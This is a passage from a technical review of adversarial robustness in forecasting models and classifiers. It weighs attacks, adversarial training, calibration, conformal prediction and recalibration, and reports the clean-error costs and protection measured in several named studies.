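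Some researchers summarise such a table by averaging over all budgets from zero to the maximum. In this example, the average from 0 to 0.3 is about 0.400 for both models, so the defence appears to make no difference. That average treats every budget as equally likely, which gives far too little weight to the clean error for a service that is almost never attacked. The separate figures are therefore more useful.

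### Lead times and extreme events

An average over the whole forecast can hide a loss at the lead times that matter most. Relative measures can mislead at short lead times, because errors on clean inputs are small there. Windmann and colleagues trained DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, to predict the oil temperature of an electricity transformer, then simulated a sensor that under-reported changes.

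| Length of forecast | Clean error | Error with the faulty sensor | Ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.018 | 0.112 | 6.2 | 0.094 |
| 96 hours | 0.106 | 0.188 | 1.8 | 0.082 |

These are mean squared errors, scaled so that the temperature has a variance of 1 in the training data. The fault added about the same error to both forecasts, but the short forecast is over three times as fragile when judged by the ratio, because its error was smaller to begin with. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on foundation models usually caused a larger relative increase in error for short forecasts, and they suggest the same explanation. An engineer should therefore report clean and attacked errors in physical units at each lead time, and calculate ratios from those.

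The engineer should report results for extreme cases separately, because smoothing affects them most. These cases should be selected by their inputs, or false alarms should be counted alongside missed events. Scoring only the days when an extreme event occurred rewards exaggeration, since a model that forecast a hurricane every day would do well. Extreme events are also rare, so small differences between models may be due to chance. If one model misses four of 20 storms and another misses six, the engineer can't tell from that test which is better.

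### False protection

A model looks robust if the attack used to test it is too weak. Zhang and colleagues attacked four foundation models with 300 steps of PGD and with a random search called SimBA. SimBA picks a pattern at random from a fixed list and adds a little of it to the input. It keeps the change if the forecast gets worse, and otherwise tries subtracting the pattern. The table gives the average increase in error over 16 budgets for weather readings from Jena, Germany.

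| Model | Increase under PGD | Increase under random search |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 3,832% | 219% |
| Moirai | 64% | 13% |
| UniTS | 40% | 4% |
| TimeMoE | 4% | 41% |

TimeMoE appears ten times as robust as UniTS under PGD but only a tenth as robust under the random search. The gap was similar on retail sales data, with increases of 8% under PGD and 71% under the random search.

PGD probably failed because TimeMoE uses only a few of its sub-networks for each input. The gradient describes the effect of changing the input slightly while the same sub-networks handle it, but not the effect of switching to different ones. The random search runs the model on each changed input, so it can find harmful switches.

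Zhang and colleagues did not run PGD on two other models, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, because these sort input values into bins before processing them and so have no usable gradient. The random search still raised TabPFN-TS's error by 52% to 250%, depending on the dataset.

Adversarial training can produce false protection in a model that had none before. Training on PGD examples rewards any change that makes PGD fail, including one that only hides the gradient. Several checks can expose this:

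- A larger budget should never reduce the damage, because it includes every alteration that a smaller one allows.
- With an unlimited budget, the attacker should be able to make the forecast extremely bad.
- Many small steps should do at least as much harm as one large step.
- An attacker who knows the outcome should never leave the error below the clean error, since leaving the input alone would do better.

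Anand and Pappas attacked forecasts of a river's flow and report a lower error under one PGD attack (8.89) than on clean inputs (10.62). Either the attack failed or the two figures come from different test points.

The gradient-free attack multiplies the whole input history by one number, chosen to keep the forecast's error just below the alarm threshold. The attacker has to know the outcome but needs no access to the model. For daily births in the United States, PGD barely changed the forecaster's error, from 379.1 to 379.5, while scaling raised it to 922.4. On San Francisco road traffic, scaling caused nearly four times as much error as PGD. These tests used ordinary models, and the results do not include the scaling attack on the adversarially trained models.

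The engineer must compute new attacks for the defended model. Zhang and colleagues found that alterations designed for one foundation model had little effect on others. Alterations designed for the original model could therefore fail against the defended one just because it is a different model.

A reasonable test runs PGD with several step sizes and random starting points, a random search, and any simple attack that suits the data. For each test window, the engineer keeps the largest error any of them causes. If one attack causes errors of 9 and 3 on two windows and another causes 2 and 8, their averages are 6 and 5, but an attacker who can choose between them for each window causes an average error of 8.5.

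### State-space forecasters

Anand and Pappas studied a state-space forecaster, which keeps a set of internal numbers and updates them with each new reading. They applied their detector-limited fine-tuning to three public series and reported all four mean absolute errors for each, in the series' own units.

On road traffic, fine-tuning raised the clean error by 6%, from 0.01206 to 0.01274, and lowered the attacked error by 5%, from 0.06922 to 0.06549. This is the clearest trade-off in the results, but the protection is slight. An attack still raises the fine-tuned model's error to about five times its clean error.

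Fine-tuning improved the river-flow model's forecasts in general but did not make it less sensitive to the attack. The clean error fell by 31%, from 10.62 to 7.35, and the attacked error by 16%, from 12.06 to 10.10. However, the attack added 2.75 to the fine-tuned model's error, compared with 1.44 for the original model.

On the births data, fine-tuning lowered both errors by about 3%. The PGD attack had added 1.2 births to an error of 379.1, so there was almost nothing to protect against. The scaling attack suggests that PGD was too weak a test. The attacks could also differ in size between the original and fine-tuned models, because each attack grew until it reached the alarm threshold.

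In the electricity experiment described earlier, the original model's average clean error was 48.2 kW. Anand and Pappas fine-tuned three versions of it, two against attacks limited by different detectors and one against attacks of limited size. These versions had average clean errors between 46.2 and 46.4 kW. Anand and Pappas report errors under attack for the fine-tuned models but not for the original, so the experiment does not measure the protection gained.

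### Fine-tuned foundation models

In the first version of their study, from May 2025, Zhang and colleagues only diagnosed the weakness of foundation models and left defences to later work. In the December 2025 revision, they report that simple adversarial fine-tuning makes the models substantially more robust with little downside, even when the fine-tuning data come from another field. Their summary of this result includes no figure for the change in clean error.

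That figure matters particularly for a foundation model, whose main attraction is good accuracy on new series without further training. Fine-tuning it on altered traffic data might protect its electricity forecasts but also make them less accurate. The engineer needs to measure both errors on the series the model will forecast in practice.

Large relative gains are also easier to achieve when the undefended model is this weak. On electricity data, TimesFM had a clean error of 0.27, as a fraction of the average load, and PGD made the error about 28 times as large. A defence that removed 90% of the attacked error would still leave almost three times the clean error. TimesFM was among the most accurate of the six models on clean data, so high clean accuracy did not mean that a model was robust to attack.

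Relative measures can also make a poor model look robust, because a model with a large clean error has less accuracy to lose. A larger version of TimesFM withstood PGD better than the standard one, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its weak forecasts on clean data. A defended model's ratio of attacked to clean error can likewise improve because its clean error has risen.

### Sensor faults instead of attacks

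The most carefully controlled of the recent experiments did not test attacks at all. Windmann and colleagues trained models with PGD and then tested them on eight simulated sensor faults:

- four that altered values, through drift, damped readings, random noise or a single spike
- two that stretched or compressed time
- two that removed information, through a stuck sensor or missing data

The severity of each fault varied at random from zero to very strong. The random noise, for example, had a standard deviation of up to one standard deviation of the series. These faults can be far larger than an alteration meant to escape notice, but they are not aimed in the most harmful direction.

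The four datasets covered air pollution in Beijing, a wind turbine's power, measurements from an electricity transformer, and freeway lane occupancy around San Francisco. On each dataset, the researchers compared five model designs with and without PGD training and averaged the differences.

PGD training helped most on the air pollution and wind power datasets, where it lowered the mean squared error under each model's worst fault by 0.038 and 0.026 respectively. The lowest such errors among the ordinary models were 0.352 and 0.368, so these are reductions of very roughly 11% and 7%. The error on clean data hardly changed, rising by 0.004 for air pollution (95% interval −0.006 to 0.014) and falling by 0.005 for wind power. The intervals describe variation between the five designs and would probably be wider if they included variation between seeds.

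On the transformer data, PGD training made almost no difference to clean error or fault-time error. On the freeway data, Windmann and colleagues' main measure, the ratio of fault-time error to clean error, rose by 0.023. The interval for this rise, −0.008 to 0.062, includes zero, though the average ratio rose with all three seeds.

A higher ratio of fault-time error to clean error did not mean worse forecasts. On the freeway data, PGD training lowered the average clean error by 0.020 and the average fault-time error by 0.016. In a hypothetical model with a clean error of 0.600 and a fault-time error of 0.900, reductions of that size would bring the errors to 0.580 and 0.884 and raise the ratio from 1.50 to 1.52. Both errors fall, but the ratio rises because the clean error falls by a larger proportion.

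The ratio can also make the worse model look better. In air pollution forecasting, training with random noise lowered the ratio by 0.146, slightly more than PGD training did (0.136). But noise training raised the clean error by 0.026 and lowered the fault-time error by only 0.018, less than half as much as PGD training did. An operator would prefer the PGD-trained models both on clean data and during faults.

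The type of fault probably explains the differences between datasets. On the air-pollution and wind-power data, the most harmful faults were noise and other altered values, which resemble the limited changes PGD training makes to many values. On the transformer and freeway data, the most harmful faults were stuck sensors and missing readings, which are unlike anything in PGD training. However, the first two datasets also had a single target and a six-hour forecast, while the other two had many targets and a 96-hour forecast, so comparing the two pairs doesn't isolate the effect of fault type.

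### The recent results together

The table lists the recent experiments that report clean errors. The figures for Anand and Pappas are errors before and after adversarial fine-tuning, and those for Windmann and colleagues are average changes in standardised mean squared error.

| Study and series | Test | Clean error | Error under attack or fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and Pappas, road traffic | PGD below an alarm threshold | 0.0121 → 0.0127 (+6%) | 0.0692 → 0.0655 (−5%) |
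| Anand and Pappas, river flow | PGD below an alarm threshold | 10.6 → 7.4 (−31%) | 12.1 → 10.1 (−16%) |
| Anand and Pappas, births | PGD below an alarm threshold | 379 → 366 (−3%) | 380 → 367 (−3%) |
| Anand and Pappas, electricity | PGD below an alarm threshold | 48.2 → 46.4 kW (−4%) | not given → 225 kW |
| Windmann and colleagues, air pollution | Worst of eight faults | +0.004 | −0.038 |
| Windmann and colleagues, wind power | Worst of eight faults | −0.005 | −0.026 |
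| Windmann and colleagues, transformer | Worst of eight faults | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Windmann and colleagues, freeway traffic | Worst of eight faults | −0.020 | −0.016 |

The clean error rose in only two of the eight rows, and by at most 6%. This is reasonable evidence that mild adversarial training need not reduce average accuracy much on sensor and demand series. It is weaker evidence about strong training, because a larger budget would flatten the forecasts more, and because Windmann and colleagues chose their settings by clean error.

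The evidence of protection against deliberate attacks is much weaker. Only the road-traffic row has both a baseline under attack and an attack that did serious damage, and its error under attack fell by just 5%. The fault results are better controlled, but a model that copes with random noise can still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack.

All eight rows are averages, so losses in extreme cases could be larger. None comes from a weather model that forecasts a whole map. Small differences in the input can grow with each step of such a model, so applying the 6% figure to it would be a guess.

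### Experiments before 2025

Older experiments mostly tested whether adversarial training could make a forecaster more robust, and they used models that newer ones have since surpassed. In their wind-power study, Heinrich and colleagues scored robustness from 0 to 1, based on how much an attack harmed the forecast and how close it came to the attacker's goal. A network that forecast wind power across Germany scored below 0.10 after ordinary training and above 0.46 after adversarial training. A different network, which forecast power for single wind farms, scored above 0.78 under every attack they tried. The difference between the two networks was therefore at least as large as the smallest gain from adversarial training. The score does not include error on unattacked data, so it does not measure how much accuracy adversarial training sacrificed.

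Liu and colleagues, who attacked one series by altering others, compared adversarial training with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and combines the resulting forecasts. Both defences protected their forecaster better than simpler baselines did. In the newer fault tests, randomised smoothing changed Windmann and colleagues' ratio by no more than 0.002 on three of the four datasets, whereas PGD adversarial training lowered it by 0.136 on air pollution. Smoothing a finished model with a little noise can do little about the large faults used in those tests.

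In 2023, Fan Liu and colleagues proposed reinforced dynamic adversarial training for road traffic forecasting. They found that standard adversarial training did not defend well against an attacker who alters different road sensors at different times. Their method uses reinforcement learning to choose which sensors to alter during training. It beat the other defences they tried on two traffic datasets, which is further evidence that training has to match the attack.

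Other early work used adversarial training mainly or only to improve clean forecasts, rather than for security. In 2019, Fuli Feng and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a stock would rise or fall, and altered the network's internal features during training. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 57% on one set of stocks and from about 52% to 53% on another. In 2021, Zhiyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed adaptively scaled adversarial training (ASAT), which varies the size of the alteration between time steps. They reported better clean forecasts and greater robustness on financial data.

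Such improvements are plausible, since smoothing reduces overfitting and financial data are noisy. But ordinary differences in testing could explain gains of one or two points. With 4,000 independent test cases, the standard error of a single accuracy figure near 50% is about 0.8 points. Stocks tend to move together, so the effective number of cases is smaller and the error larger. Adversarial training also adds at least two settings, the size of the alteration and the weight of the attacked examples, so the defended model usually gets more tuning than the original.

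In the newer electricity experiment, clean error fell from 48.2 to about 46.3 kW, but the cause is hard to identify. Anand and Pappas attribute the fall to reduced overfitting. Yet three quite different kinds of attack produced almost the same improvement, as would happen if it came from the extra updates rather than the attacks. The tests also used only 50 data points. If the difference between the two models' errors has a standard deviation of 10 kW across points, the standard error of the average difference is about 1.4 kW, and an improvement of 1.9 kW could be chance.

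Comparisons with two further models would help to show whether the gains come from adversarial training itself. One would be given the same number of extra updates on clean data, and the other would be trained with an ordinary penalty on large weights, tuned as carefully as the adversarial training. In Windmann and colleagues' freeway tests, combining several ordinary models lowered the clean error by 0.017, nearly as much as PGD training did, and the fault-time error by 0.037, more than twice as much.

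## Measuring what happens to the model's confidence

The figures in the previous section measure errors in single forecast values. They do not show what happens to a model's uncertainty estimates for those values, which is what Mahendran and colleagues worry about most.

"Loss of confidence" can mean that the model's ranges become wider, such as 16° to 24° instead of 18° to 22°. Wider ranges make the forecast less useful, but they are appropriate if the model's errors have grown in proportion. The ranges may also stop matching the outcomes, so that a 90% range contains 98% of them, or only 75%. A model whose ranges are right on most days may still give a hurricane a 20% chance when it should give 50%. These faults can occur separately, so an engineer has to test for each.

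### Testing the stated range

Suppose the one-input model in the earlier worked example now states a normal distribution with mean $wx$ and a standard deviation σ that is the same for every input. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the stated distribution gives the actual outcome a high probability:

$$\log\sigma + \frac{(y-wx)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The best σ² is the average squared error on the inputs used in training. Ordinary training gives a weight of 1 and a σ of 0.5, which is the true size of the noise. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 gives a weight of 0.855 and sets σ² to the average worst-case squared error, 0.550, so σ is 0.74. This would be appropriate if every input were attacked, but it overstates the model's typical error on clean inputs, which is 0.52.

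The simplest test is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated range. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean. The attacker in the table knows the outcome, as it does in training.

| | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the 90% interval | 1.64 | 2.44 |
| Coverage on clean inputs | 90% | 98% |
| Coverage under attack | 70% | 94% |
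| CRPS on clean inputs | 0.282 | 0.305 |
| CRPS under attack | 0.476 | 0.432 |

Estimating coverage requires a reasonable number of forecasts. With 100 independent forecasts, the standard error of a 90% coverage figure is 3 percentage points, so an engineer could detect a rise to 98% but not one to 92%.

A histogram of the probability integral transform (PIT) shows how the forecast ranges are wrong. The PIT is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome, so an outcome at the forecast's median has a PIT of 0.5. If the forecasts are calibrated, each tenth of the scale from 0 to 1 contains a tenth of the outcomes. On clean inputs, the adversarially trained model has only 3.4% of outcomes in each outer tenth, and its histogram has a hump in the middle. The ordinary model under attack has 25% in each outer tenth, and its histogram is U-shaped. A sloped histogram would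 mean the forecasts were too high or too low on average. For an ensemble, the engineer instead ranks the outcome among the members. With 50 members there are 51 possible ranks, which should all be equally common.

A flat histogram is only weak evidence of a good forecast, as Gneiting and colleagues showed with their climatological forecaster. Ranges that are too wide in summer and too narrow in winter can also cancel out and leave the histogram flat, so the engineer should draw separate histograms for different seasons and lead times.

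The ratio of spread (σ) to error is quicker to compute. For the adversarially trained model, it is 0.74/0.52, or 1.42, on clean inputs and exactly 1 under attack, because adversarial training fitted σ to the error on attacked inputs. For the ordinary model, it is 1 on clean inputs and 0.66 under attack.

The engineer can also split the CRPS into a calibration part and a sharpness part, as Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret*, explain. If the errors are normal with standard deviation $s$, the formula given earlier for the CRPS has an average of

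$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

For a given $s$, this is lowest when σ equals $s$. Adversarial training raises the clean CRPS by 8%, from 0.282 to 0.305. Correcting the stated width alone would lower it to 0.294. About half of the increase therefore comes from ranges that are too wide, and the rest from a less accurate central forecast.

None of these averages measures errors on rare events well. When $x$ is 3, the outcome exceeds 3 half the time, but the adversarially trained model gives this a probability of 28%. An engineer can find such a fault by collecting all the forecasts that gave an event a probability of, say, 25% to 30% and counting how often the event happened. This takes many forecasts, because $x$ reaches 3 only about once in 740, or once in two years of daily forecasts. Pooling many places or several decades of past forecasts helps,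 although neighbouring places often share the same storm, so their cases aren't independent.

### Confidence in image classifiers

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen class. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. A classifier that is 95% confident and right 85% of the time has an error of 10 points.

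*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 published robust classifiers with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. The robust classifiers were consistently less confident in their wrong answers than the ordinary networks were, even on clean images. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary networks were often more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while the robust networks' confidence was still useful for identifying mistakes. On clean images, confidence was about equally useful for identifying mistakes in both groups.

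The comparison is imperfect, partly because some of the robust networks had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts lacked. Grabinski and colleagues also report an average calibration error of 0.67 for ordinary networks on clean CIFAR-10 images. This can't be a calibration error in the usual sense, because a classifier that is right 94% of the time can be overconfident by at most 6 points on average. The finding about overconfidence is more reliable than that figure, but Grabinski and colleagues say that the robust networks were not always better calibrated.

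Reducing a model's overconfidence can make it underconfident. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, measured calibration error before and after attacks that changed a network's confidence without changing its chosen class. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

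| | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.1 | 20.7 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Attack that raises confidence | 5.2 | 11.9 | 23.7 | 0.9 |
| Attack that lowers confidence | 11.9 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 13.5 |

Adversarial training made calibration error on clean images nearly seven times as large on CIFAR-10 and more than doubled it on ImageNet. Attacks that raised the adversarially trained networks' confidence improved their calibration, and on ImageNet almost removed the error, so these networks must have been underconfident on clean images. The model in the worked example is also underconfident, since its ranges are too wide on clean inputs.

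Adversarial training gave large protection on ImageNet. The most harmful attack, which lowered the probability of the correct class, raised the ordinary network's calibration error to 47.2 points, while no attack at that budget raised the adversarially trained network's error above 13.5. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training was not worthwhile by this measure, because the adversarially trained network had a higher error without any attack (20.7) than the ordinary network had under the worst of these attacks (18.8). Attacks that also changed the chosen class would have harmed the ordinary network much more.

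Attacks on confidence matter for forecasting too. Suppose a grid operator sets reserve capacity from the top of the model's predicted range for demand. An attacker could narrow that range without changing the central forecast, and an engineer who monitored only the RMSE would not notice.

Emde and colleagues also estimate the largest calibration error that any alteration of the input within a budget could cause. They use classifiers that average their predictions over many noisy copies of the input, which limits how far an attacker can move the confidence. At the largest budget they tested on CIFAR-10, the estimate for adversarially trained classifiers was 56.4 points. Fine-tuning them on attacks aimed at calibration reduced it to 47.1, while fine-tuning on ordinary adversarial attacks reduced it to 51.7, so about half the improvement came from further training of any kind. At large budgets,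 the classifiers with the highest guaranteed accuracy also tended to have the worst guaranteed calibration.

Calibration and vulnerability are related even in networks without a defence. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) sorted test images into ten groups by how large an alteration it took to change the network's answer. The network was generally most overconfident on the images that were easiest to attack, and its calibration error was close to zero on the hardest. On ImageNet, however, the easiest group was fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues then improved calibration by softening the training labels of easily attacked images, without training on the attacks. Engineers could apply a similar test to a forecasting model by grouping past forecasts according to how far a small attack moves them, then checking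 coverage in each group.

Bad calibration can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that several overconfident classifiers, some of them adversarially trained, lost much of their apparent robustness after a simple recalibration. When every probability is almost 0 or 1, the error has almost no slope for an attacker to follow. An engineer should therefore recalibrate a classifier before attacking it, and should attack not only a forecaster's likelihood but also, directly, its mean and the ends of its range.

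### Prediction sets under attack

Conformal prediction builds an interval from a model's past errors, so it works even for a model that outputs no uncertainty estimate. To make a 90% interval from 999 past forecasts, the engineer sorts the absolute errors from smallest to largest and extends the interval by the 900th error on either side of the new forecast. The interval then contains at least 90% of future outcomes on average, provided future cases resemble past ones. For a classifier, the method gives a set of labels, and a larger set means more uncertainty.

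An attack breaks the condition that future cases resemble past ones. Attacking the calibration data in the same way can restore it, but *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) shows that the prediction sets may then become too large to be useful. The table gives the average number of labels per set for a coverage target of 90%.

| | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
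|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, clean images | 1.03 | 2.39 |
| Adversarially trained model, clean images | 1.62 | 6.19 |
| Ordinary model under PGD | nearly all | nearly all |
| Adversarially trained model under PGD | 3.10 | 23.79 |

On clean images, adversarial training made the prediction sets 57% larger on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 times as large on CIFAR-100. These sets contained the right label 97% and 93% of the time, respectively, which is above the target, so part of the extra size may be unnecessary. Under attack, only the adversarially trained models produced sets that still narrowed down the answer.

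Accuracy under attack did not predict the size of the sets. On CIFAR-100, TRADES, the consistency penalty for classifiers, was more accurate under PGD than standard adversarial training (32% against 28%), but its sets were larger (27.6 labels against 23.8). Liu, Cui and colleagues also shrank the sets by giving more weight in training to images whose correct class ranked high but not first. On clean CIFAR-100 images, this reduced the average set from 6.19 labels to 5.21, while accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.5%. The large sets are therefore partly due to the choice of training objective.

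An engineer rarely knows how strong an attack will be. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) varied the attack strength separately for the calibration and test images. Coverage rose with the strength used in calibration, so sets calibrated on clean images had too little coverage under attack. A suitable calibration attack kept coverage between 88% and 92% across a range of test attacks. According to their theory, this range of attacks is wider when the model's slopes are smaller. Consistent with this, coverage in the worked example stays between 88% and 92% over a span of attack budgets about 0.10 wide for the ordinary model and 0.12 wide for the adversarially trained one. Qian and Xing used only FGSM, so a multi-step attack could reduce coverage further.

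Other methods try to guarantee coverage for every alteration within a budget, which makes their sets larger. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) reports that sets from an earlier such method, which averages over random noise, contained an average of about 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet. Guaranteeing coverage for most alterations instead of all of them removed about 20 labels from each average. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) found a flaw in the earlier method's guarantee. Its baseline put every label in the set, and its own methods made the sets up to 4.4 times smaller on CIFAR-10 and up to 16.9 times smaller on ImageNet.

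### What this means for forecasts

Few studies measure coverage or CRPS for adversarially trained forecasters. Zhang and colleagues use CRPS as one measure of accuracy when they attack time-series foundation models. Comparing CRPS before and after adversarial fine-tuning, on both clean and attacked series, would provide much of the missing evidence.

The best-known use of adversarial examples to improve predicted distributions is in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). It combines several networks, each of which outputs a mean and a variance, and adds adversarial examples to their training to smooth the predicted distributions. For regression, the alteration was 1% of each input's range in the training data. In the worked example, with 1,000 training points, that would be a budget of about 0.065. If clean and altered inputs had equal weight,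 a 90% interval would cover about 92% of clean outcomes, so a budget this small does little harm to calibration, though it may also bring little benefit. *NOMU* (2021), another method for estimating uncertainty, leaves out the adversarial step because the 2016 paper had noted that its benefit fell quickly as more networks were added.

The classifier results carry over best to a forecaster that outputs its own standard deviation or quantiles. Such a model learns its uncertainty from its errors on attacked inputs, as the classifiers did, so it should also be underconfident on clean inputs. The degree of underconfidence depends on the attack budget relative to the noise. In the worked example, reducing the budget from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers coverage on clean inputs from 98% to 94%. Image classifiers are an extreme case, because an ordinary attack can reduce their accuracy from over 90% to almost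 zero.

Ordinary classifiers are often overconfident, so lowering their confidence can improve their calibration at first. GenCast's spread–skill ratio, however, was usually close to 1 before any defence, so a general widening of its ranges could only make its calibration worse.

For an ensemble made by varying the starting conditions, adversarial training could have the opposite effect and make the forecasts overconfident. Suppose the noise in the worked example is uncertainty about the true value of $x$, and the forecaster runs the model on many versions of $x$ that differ by a standard deviation of 0.5. With a weight of 1, the forecasts also have a standard deviation of 0.5, which matches the error. With a weight of 0.855, the spread shrinks to 0.43 while the error grows to 0.52. A 90% interval then covers only 82% of clean outcomes. Under attack it covers 61%, compared with 70% for the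 undefended ensemble, because adversarial training shrinks the intervals by more than it weakens the attack.

In GenCast, the size of the variation produced by the random noise depends on the errors seen in training. Adversarial training could increase that variation, but it could also slow the growth of differences between ensemble members from one step to the next. Nobody can tell from the classifier results which effect would be larger, so an engineer would have to measure the spread at each lead time.

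### Recalibrating after the training

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's probabilities to match outcomes on held-out data. The usual method for classifiers, temperature scaling, divides all the class scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. Park and colleagues argue that label smoothing improves calibration in much the same way, because it shrinks the model's features and therefore its scores. For a forecaster that outputs a standard deviation σ, the engineer can multiply every σ by one number, which in the worked example is 0.52/0.74, or 0.70.

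The correction needs little data or computing, and it restores average coverage on clean inputs to 90%. But it also narrows the interval, so the shift caused by an attack is more likely to leave the true value outside it. The table compares calibration on clean data and on attacked data, using a budget of 0.3 throughout.

| Model | Calibration data | Width of the 90% interval | Clean coverage | Coverage under attack |
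|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | clean | 1.64 | 90% | 70% |
| Adversarially trained | clean | 1.71 | 90% | 75% |
| Ordinary | attacked | 2.24 | 98% | 90% |
| Adversarially trained | attacked | 2.23 | 97% | 90% |

Recalibration on clean data reduces the adversarially trained model's coverage under attack from 94% to 75%, only five points above the ordinary model's. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from its wide intervals. An engineer could get the same protection by widening the ordinary model's intervals, without making the central forecast less accurate.

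That conclusion depends on the example having only one input. With the four identical sensors described earlier and an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, spreading the weight evenly narrows the interval needed for 90% coverage under attack from 2.24 to 1.94, without reducing clean accuracy. The image classifiers gained far more, because the ordinary ones needed nearly every label to keep their coverage under attack. An engineer can find out how much a forecaster gains by calibrating both models on attacked data and comparing the widths of their intervals.

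Recalibrating the width can also make forecasts of extremes worse. At $x = 3$, the true probability of an outcome above 3 is 50%, but recalibration on clean data lowers the forecast probability from 28% to 20% because it narrows the distribution and leaves its centre too low. The 90% interval covers 91% of outcomes near $x = 0$ but only 80% at $x = 3$, where nearly all the misses fall above it. A more flexible recalibration could also move the centre, but in this example that would undo the defence. Separate corrections for extreme cases have the same drawback, and there are few such cases to fit them on.

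An operator can also keep recalibrating as outcomes arrive. Deshpande and colleagues propose a method that tracks how often outcomes fall below each stated level and adjusts later forecasts to match. For example, if 98% of outcomes have fallen below the stated 90% point, the method learns to label that point 98%. On building energy-efficiency data, it reduced the calibration error from 0.33 to 0.12. They prove that long-run calibration holds to within a chosen tolerance even if an adversary picks the data, and that the average CRPS is at most slightly worse than the original model's.

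This guarantee applies to the average over time, not to any particular forecast. If an attacker tampers with 1% of forecasts and the intervals cover 70% of those outcomes, 90.2% coverage on the rest brings the total to 90%. The recalibrated forecasts would pass the test while remaining overconfident on the tampered ones.

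## Reducing the cost or using another defence

Applying adversarial training more mildly often keeps a good part of its protection while reducing accuracy much less. Other defences leave the forecasting model unchanged and work on its inputs or forecasts.

### Milder adversarial training

The first small amount of smoothing gives the most protection relative to the clean error it adds. In the worked example with one input, training at a budget of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.957, compared with 0.855 at a budget of 0.3. Against attacks of size 0.3, the milder training lowers the worst-case error from 0.579 to 0.564, about half the reduction achieved by training at 0.3, which lowers it to 0.550. The milder training raises the clean error by only 0.002, compared with 0.021 for training at 0.3. This is because the clean error grows with the square of the lost weight, while the worst-case error at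 first falls in proportion to it.

Lowering λ, the share of the training objective that comes from attacked inputs, has the same effect here as reducing the budget. With the budget kept at 0.3, a λ of about 0.23 also gives a weight of 0.957. In a neural network, the two adjustments differ. Training at a small budget excludes larger alterations, so the forecast can still jump sharply just outside the budget. A low λ keeps the full-size attacks in training but reduces their influence. An engineer with a good estimate of the attacker's real budget therefore has reason to lower λ first.

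Training only on false sensitivities, as Mahendran and colleagues suggest, should harm the forecasts even less, because the model keeps its response to all other changes. They also recommend red-teaming, in which a designated team attacks the system to find its weaknesses. That team could supply the alterations to train on. But this training protects only against weaknesses that somebody has already found, and a model that takes in millions of values may have many more.

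Brief fine-tuning starts from an accurate model and changes it with few updates. *SIFT* (2026) describes a related method that adapts time-series foundation models to a new field while penalising differences between the forecasts from original and perturbed inputs. The method is meant to stop the model from fitting spurious patterns, so the paper provides little evidence about resistance to attack. Fine-tuning also lets an engineer choose from a range of versions after a single run, by saving a copy of the model every few hundred updates.

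### Choosing the operating point

The engineer can choose between versions of the model by plotting each one's error under attack against its error on clean data. The table gives invented figures for five versions of a model that forecasts a city's electricity demand, each trained with a larger λ than the last.

| Version | Clean error (MW) | Attacked error (MW) | Attacked error removed per extra MW of clean error |
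|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.0 | 60 | |
| A | 20.2 | 45 | 75 |
| B | 20.6 | 36 | 22.5 |
| C | 21.5 | 31 | 5.6 |
| D | 23.5 | 29 | 1 |
| E | 24.0 | 33 | none |

The engineer can reject E because D has lower errors of both kinds. The last column compares each version with the one above it. A given gain in protection loses little accuracy up to B and a lot after C, so the curve bends between them. An operator who will accept a 3% loss of accuracy should choose B. D would make sense only for an operator who expects very frequent attacks.

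Small differences on the curve may be due to chance. If clean error varies by 0.3 MW between random seeds, one training run of each version cannot show that A is more accurate than B. The curve for extreme cases may also bend earlier.

Averaging the forecasts of two versions of the model gives intermediate trade-offs between clean and attacked error without more training. An equal mix of the ordinary model and C has an error of at most 20.75 MW on clean inputs and 45.5 MW under attack, which are the averages of the two models' separate errors. The mix's errors may be lower, because the two models' errors partly cancel.

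### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing combines the forecasts from many noisy copies of the input and needs no retraining. An alteration much smaller than the added noise has little effect on the overall distribution of these copies. This makes it possible to prove a limit, called a certificate, on how much such an alteration can change the combined forecast.

Suppose that the noise on each input value has a standard deviation σ, and that a share $p$ of the noisy forecasts show some event. After an alteration of ℓ2 size $\|\delta\|_2$, that share must stay between

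$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

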